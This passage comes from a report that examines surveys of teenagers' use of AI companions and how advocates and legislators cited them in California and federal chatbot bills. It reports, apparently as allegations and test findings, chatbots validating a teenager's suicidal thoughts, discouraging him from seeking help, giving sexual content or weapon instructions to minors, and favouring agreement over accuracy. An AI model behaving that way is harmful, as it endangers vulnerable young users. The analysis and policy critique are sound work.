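Robb thought the 72% figure might be too high. Klein reported that he called it "eyepopping" and wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT. The report also lists as a limitation that respondents may have counted ordinary ChatGPT use, such as homework help, despite the definition. Robb said that even if the number is somewhat inflated, "it's likely still a lot of kids".

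Jacqueline Nesi, who researches teenagers' use of technology, wrote in *Are AI companions replacing real friends?*, a post in her newsletter Techno Sapiens, that the results "hinge almost entirely on the definition" of AI companions, which she reprinted in full. According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, she thought the numbers might be slightly inflated if teenagers had counted any chatbot as a companion.

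The survey's other answers suggest that the confusion could be more than slight. The definition describes a social use of AI, but only 33% of teens chose any of the social purposes on the list. So at least 39% of all teens, more than half of those counted as users, said they had used a companion but chose no social purpose. Some may have chatted with a character for fun or tried one once out of curiosity, while others probably had ordinary chatbots in mind.

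The 33% figure is a better estimate of how many teenagers use AI socially, because someone who uses ChatGPT only for homework has little reason to choose friendship, role-play or emotional support. It is less than half the headline number, but it still means one teenager in three uses AI this way, which supports Robb's reply.

### Other surveys of teenagers and chatbots

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between September 25 and October 9, 2025. It recruited all of them through a random panel, with no volunteers. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that 64% had used an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". This is lower than Common Sense Media's 72%, although Pew asked about chatbots of every kind and about five months later.

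Pew's margin of error is 3.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some teenagers may have thought Pew's "ever use" question was about current habits and not counted a chatbot they had tried once. The volunteers in the Common Sense survey may also have used AI more than other teenagers, but Robb and Mann did not publish the volunteers' answers separately. Ignoring the weights, if the random panel had matched Pew's 64%, about 87% of the volunteers would have had to be users to produce the survey's overall result.

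Pew also asked about six chatbots by name and found that 59% of teens used ChatGPT, 9% used Character.AI and 3% used Claude. Pew did not ask about Replika, Nomi or other specialist apps, so the total for such apps could be somewhat higher than 9%, but it would have to be many times higher to approach 72%. Most of the users in the Common Sense survey must therefore have been thinking of general-purpose chatbots, whether or not they used them as companions.

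McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Teens Use and View AI*, from the same Pew survey, that 12% of teens had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Robb and Mann had also found 12% for emotional or mental health support. The two surveys largely agree on this narrower use and differ mainly on how many teens have used a companion at all.

Common Sense Media's 2026 surveys did not repeat the question about companions. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, published in June 2026, drew on a survey of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 that the polling firm SSRS conducted in March. In that survey, 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Taken at face value, the 2025 results would mean that companion use that spring was about as common as chatbot use of any kind a year later. This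 is another sign that many teenagers had counted ordinary chatbot use as companion use.

SSRS interviewed young people before its own survey to check how they understood the questionnaire, according to its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Robb and Mann's methodology doesn't mention such a check, which could have shown whether teenagers distinguished using ChatGPT from using it "as a companion".

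For the October report, Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their free time. The survey grouped chatbots and companions together, so its results don't show how many of them use companions. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a Common Sense Media research group, reports that 77% of teens had used AI in their free time. Only 11% of teen users enjoyed it "a lot". Supreet Mann, Robb's co-author on the 2025 survey, suggested that many teens may use AI as a tool, much like a search engine, or have mixed feelings about it.

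| Survey | Ages | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 13–17 | Use of AI companions, including ChatGPT or Claude "as companions" | 72% |
| Faverio and Sidoti, September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Ever use an AI chatbot | 64% |
| Faverio and Sidoti, September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Ever use Character.AI | 9% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
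| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 13–15 | Have used AI chatbots | 71% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 16–17 | Have used AI chatbots | 77% |
| Common Sense Media, published October 2026 | 13–17 | Have used AI in free time | 77% |

Some later surveys found much more emotional use than Pew did. In the June report, 37% of young AI users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, which is about 32% of everyone aged 9 to 17. In a survey of 5,500 students of the same ages by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also for companionship or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

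Use may have grown since 2025, but the questions also differed. Common Sense Media asked how often young people used AI to discuss feelings or problems, and more than a third of those who ever did so did it less than once a month. Only 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all respondents, did it at least weekly. Asking a chatbot about exam nerves once and confiding in it every night both count as emotional use, so the share who have ever used it this way is a poor measure of how much anyone relies on it.

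### Evidence about harm

A one-time survey can't show whether companions harm teenagers. Robb and Mann reported no measure of loneliness or mental health, so their results don't show whether users are worse off than non-users. The press release nevertheless described companions as "already impacting teens’ social development". In it, Jim Steyer spoke of "a generation that’s replacing human connection with machines", though 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions.

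The survey's closest evidence of direct harm is that 34% of users had felt uncomfortable. Most of them had felt this way only once or twice, and 6% of users said it happened frequently. Users were not asked what had happened, so their answers could refer to anything from a sexual message to an odd reply. Robb and Mann rightly point out that the other 66% were not necessarily safe, because teenagers may not recognize harmful content or may not want to report it.

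In the June 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. The question and the ages were both different, so the lower figure does not mean that chatbots had become safer. Only a third of those affected had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

The same uncertainty applies to the serious conversations that users had with companions instead of people. A teenager who asks a chatbot about a problem may be avoiding a parent who would have helped, or may have had nobody else to ask. About half of the users who reported such conversations had done this only once or twice.

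Later surveys did measure wellbeing, and linked heavier AI use to loneliness. In the June report, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media cautioned that AI might make young people lonelier, that lonely young people might turn to AI, or that something else might cause both. The JED Foundation found worse mental health among students who used AI when in distress, and its head of research, Kayla Anderson, gave NPR a similar warning about cause. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the effect may run in both directions.

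Common Sense Media plans to repeat its AI survey with new groups of young people. The new surveys will show how use changes across the country, but not whether chatbots affect the teenagers who use them. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time or assign chatbot use at random, as the OpenAI and MIT researchers partly did with adults.

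## How the findings were used to campaign for laws

Common Sense Media was campaigning for a law on companion chatbots before it published either study. On February 3, 2025, it endorsed California's SB 243, which State Senator Steve Padilla introduced that day (Common Sense Media, 2025). In the April 30 press release about its tests, Common Sense Media also said it supported several bills in California and New York.

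The most ambitious bill was California's AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Common Sense Media was its sponsor, the California term for an outside group that promotes a bill while a legislator carries it through the legislature. The group used both studies to argue for the bill.

### SB 243 and AB 1064

SB 243, a 2025 law, lets minors use companions but makes companies take precautions. Companies need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), when companies know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

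AB 1064 changed considerably as it went through the legislature. In April, The Markup reported that it would make AI developers assess and label their systems by risk to children, and would prohibit emotionally manipulative chatbots. When the Assembly passed it in June, Common Sense Media (2025) said it "would ban AI companions for minors" and set privacy rules. The Senate then removed everything except the rules on companion chatbots. Supporters attributed the cuts to the state's budget problems, but in *AB 1064 Governor's Veto*, an analysis for the Assembly, Tosney (2025) wrote that the deleted provisions had "raised opposition concerns".

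The final version would have stopped companies from offering a companion to anyone under 18 if it was "foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- having sexual interactions with a child
- putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
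- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

Common Sense Media supported both SB 243 and AB 1064 until legislators amended SB 243, removing a requirement for outside audits among other changes. CalMatters reported that child safety advocates thought the changes conceded too much to the technology industry, and that Common Sense Media and another group, Tech Oversight, backed AB 1064 instead. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, came to support SB 243 after the changes, saying it no longer created "an overbroad ban on AI products".

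### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress.

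The Raine case turned attention to general-purpose chatbots, which Common Sense Media's reviewers had thought in April might be less risky than AI companions. By September the group was citing Raine's death alongside Sewell Setzer's in its campaign for AB 1064.

### The supporters' letter

Common Sense Media and other supporters argued for AB 1064 in a letter that Tosney quotes at length. Several sentences in the letter match the research only loosely.

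| What the supporters wrote | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Nearly three-quarters of teens had tried companions, and over half used them regularly | 72% and 52%, counting ChatGPT or Claude used "as companions" |
| About one in three use them socially and often find them as satisfying as real friends | 33% chose a social purpose; on a separate question, 31% found conversations at least as satisfying |
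| Roughly a third of users report negative experiences, such as discomfort or confiding in AI instead of people | 34% of users had felt uncomfortable; 33% had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation |
| The chatbots "easily produce" sexual content, stereotypes and dangerous advice | Testers obtained such replies, but the April report gave no failure rates |

The sentence about satisfaction combines two groups that may only partly overlap. It also omits the 67% who found companions less satisfying than friends. The line about negative experiences is more misleading, because confiding in a chatbot is not necessarily a bad experience. The supporters also did not mention that most users who had felt uncomfortable had felt that way only once or twice.

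The supporters also left out a condition when they described the test results. In April, Steyer had said that companions' advice could be deadly "if followed", but the supporters wrote that it "can have a life-threatening impact on kids". They described some claims in the Raine and Setzer lawsuits as allegations, yet went on to call the harms "the direct result of design choices", which no court had found.

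Steyer also simplified the survey's findings. When the Senate passed the bill on September 10, Common Sense Media (2025) quoted him as saying that "Three in four teens use AI companions", but the survey's 72% figure includes teenagers who had tried one once. At a press conference later that month, Common Sense Media (2025) said more accurately that teenagers "have used" them, and presented the figure alongside three teenagers' deaths and the recommendation that nobody under 18 use AI for companionship. By then nearly 70 organizations supported the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

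### Senate testimony and the GUARD Act

On September 16, 2025, Robbie Torney testified for Common Sense Media before a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) defines AI companions as dedicated apps plus general-purpose chatbots "when they are used for mental health support or emotional support", then gives the 72% figure. The definition made clear that the figure covered more than apps like Character.AI, but it also suggested that most teenagers were using AI for support, although only 12% of teens in the survey had chosen emotional or mental health support as a use.

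Torney had stronger test evidence than the group had published in April. When the group tested Meta AI in August, prompts that clearly involved self-harm or suicide led to a suitable crisis response in only about one in five conversations. He said testers could still get harmful replies from Meta AI four days before the hearing, although Meta had said the problems were fixed. But his statement that companions "consistently provide dangerous advice" went beyond the April report, in which Character.AI's safeguards had often worked.

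He asked for age assurance, with limits on under-18s' access to companions and to emotional support from chatbots. He also wanted companies to be required to test for safety and report failures, and to be liable when their systems harm children. Finally, he asked Congress to leave states free to make their own rules.

Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, with other cosponsors, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Hawley said in his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), "More than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products." If he meant the Common Sense survey, he misstated its finding, because the survey covered only 13- to 17-year-olds and the figure included anyone who had ever used an AI companion.

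Senator Chris Murphy, a cosponsor, said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". The survey does not support this. Only 9% of teens chose friendship as a use, and 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions.

### Objections to a ban

The Computer and Communications Industry Association led a coalition against AB 1064. Its members argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose AI, so companies would have to bar everyone under 18. They said a chatbot that gives ordinary weight-loss tips, for instance, could encourage disordered eating in a teenager whose illness it could not detect. They also asked whether the rule against favoring a user's beliefs over accuracy would apply when a seven-year-old asks if Santa is real. They said companies facing lawsuits would withdraw tutoring and translation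 tools from California's students.

The coalition was right that the bill reached beyond companion apps. Tosney confirmed that it covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, including the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used. But it covered only chatbots that remembered personal details, asked unprompted questions about emotions and sustained conversations about personal matters. A company could probably have offered teenagers a homework assistant that lacked at least one of these features.

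The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on free speech grounds to SB 243, rather than AB 1064. It wrote in April 2025 that the bill, as then drafted, "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later argued, by contrast, that the state can restrict an AI system operating on its own, though they acknowledged that courts were only beginning to consider the question.

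The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes bans for minors on different grounds. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) adds that a ban treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike, although they differ in maturity. This is a reasonable objection to a single age limit, but parental controls help least when parents don't know their child uses a chatbot. Torney cited earlier research by his group which found that only 37% of parents of teenage AI users knew their child used AI.

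### Newsom's veto

On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and announced that he had signed SB 243. He called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He wrote that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on a new bill the following year.

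In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the bill's defeat on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. The group said the bill would only have required companies to make AI companions safe before offering them to minors.

The disagreement was about whether any chatbot could meet the standard. Under AB 1064, compliance depended on what a companion was capable of rather than how often it failed. Common Sense Media's testers had gotten a character to give weapon instructions, and a court might well have found such a failure foreseeable once they had published it. Newsom's concern was therefore plausible, even though the bill did not ban companions outright.

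### The ballot measures

After the veto, Steyer proposed his own ballot measure. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, its existing partner, jointly backed a measure covering age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement.

Other child safety advocates objected to both the measure's contents and the process. In March, critics published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, Steyer's first advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put it on hold.

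Eight days after the open letter, Steyer praised new bills by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). He said the group's research had "documented these harms directly". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bills as building on the ballot measure's framework, so they kept some of the joint proposal.

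### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother holding his photograph at an event that day. His parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to:

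- establish users' ages, or apply the protections for children to everyone
- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce them
- turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default
- limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day
- take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human, or encouraging reliance on them for emotional support

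Only a parent can change the default settings, including the two-hour limit, so a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's cannot lift it.

Legislators softened several provisions over the summer. An earlier version required annual audits, but the final law requires them every two years, starting by 2029. It also exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032.

Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text is less strict. If the threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

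The law also covers some general-purpose chatbots, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). OpenAI supported it anyway, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Common Sense Media supported the June version but did not sponsor the bill this time. Some other supporters wanted the bill to do more, including a teachers' union that asked for a clear ban on chatbots that simulate friendship with children. TechNet argued that a two-hour limit made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

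### Three policies compared

Common Sense Media has at different times supported three policies for teenagers.

| Policy | Example | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| No use under 18 | The April 2025 recommendation | Keep minors out |
| No use unless the chatbot is safe | AB 1064 | Keep minors out unless the chatbot is not foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Use with limits | SB 1119 | Assess risks, restrict use and take reasonable measures against harm |

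Banning all minors from AI companions is the simplest rule to understand, but it also removes whatever benefits some of them get. AB 1064 would have allowed a safer product, with the burden of proof on its maker. The April tests support that approach best, because even one easily obtained reply shows what a chatbot can produce.

Under SB 1119, a company is judged on whether it took reasonable measures to prevent failures, even though some will still happen. Judging that requires failure rates, which the April report did not include. Neither study tested whether time limits protect teenagers, so the one-hour and two-hour limits are based on something other than the studies' findings.

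Steyer's wording has also changed. In 2025 he said companions were not safe for anyone under 18. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, he said no one under 18 should use "unsafe" companions, which leaves open the possibility of safe ones. Common Sense Media (2026) said New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill in June 2026 after more than a year of work by the group.

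### How far the research influenced the laws

The research shaped the campaign for AB 1064, since the bill's sponsor and its allies cited both studies in their letter, but the bill did not become law. SB 243 can't have come from either study, because Padilla introduced it months before they were released. Common Sense Media had stopped supporting SB 243 by the time Newsom signed it.

The research's influence on SB 1119 is harder to trace. The bill's rules against companions engaging in romance, claiming to be human or discouraging users from seeking outside help address behavior that the testers documented, but families had alleged similar behavior in lawsuits. In its July 2026 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed cases of suicide and violence and quoted a letter from 42 attorneys general. Its figure for the share of teenagers who use companions, roughly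 half, came from a Minnesota report.

The law is named after Raine, whose death drew attention to a product that the April tests had not focused on. The studies may have made legislators more receptive, but there is no evidence that legislators would have voted differently without them. Common Sense Media's influence as a lobbying group is easier to see, because SB 1119 drew on the ballot measure the group had developed with OpenAI.

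### Federal bills

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended GUARD Act 22 to 0, according to a post quoted by Townhall. The amended bill would still ban AI companions for minors. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide, according to *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would leave state laws in place, as Torney had asked.

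Other senators prefer limits to a ban. In June 2026, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and parental control. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12 Westchester's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

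The House passed its own children's online safety package on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four competing proposals, including some on chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers would have to settle their differences before either version could become law.
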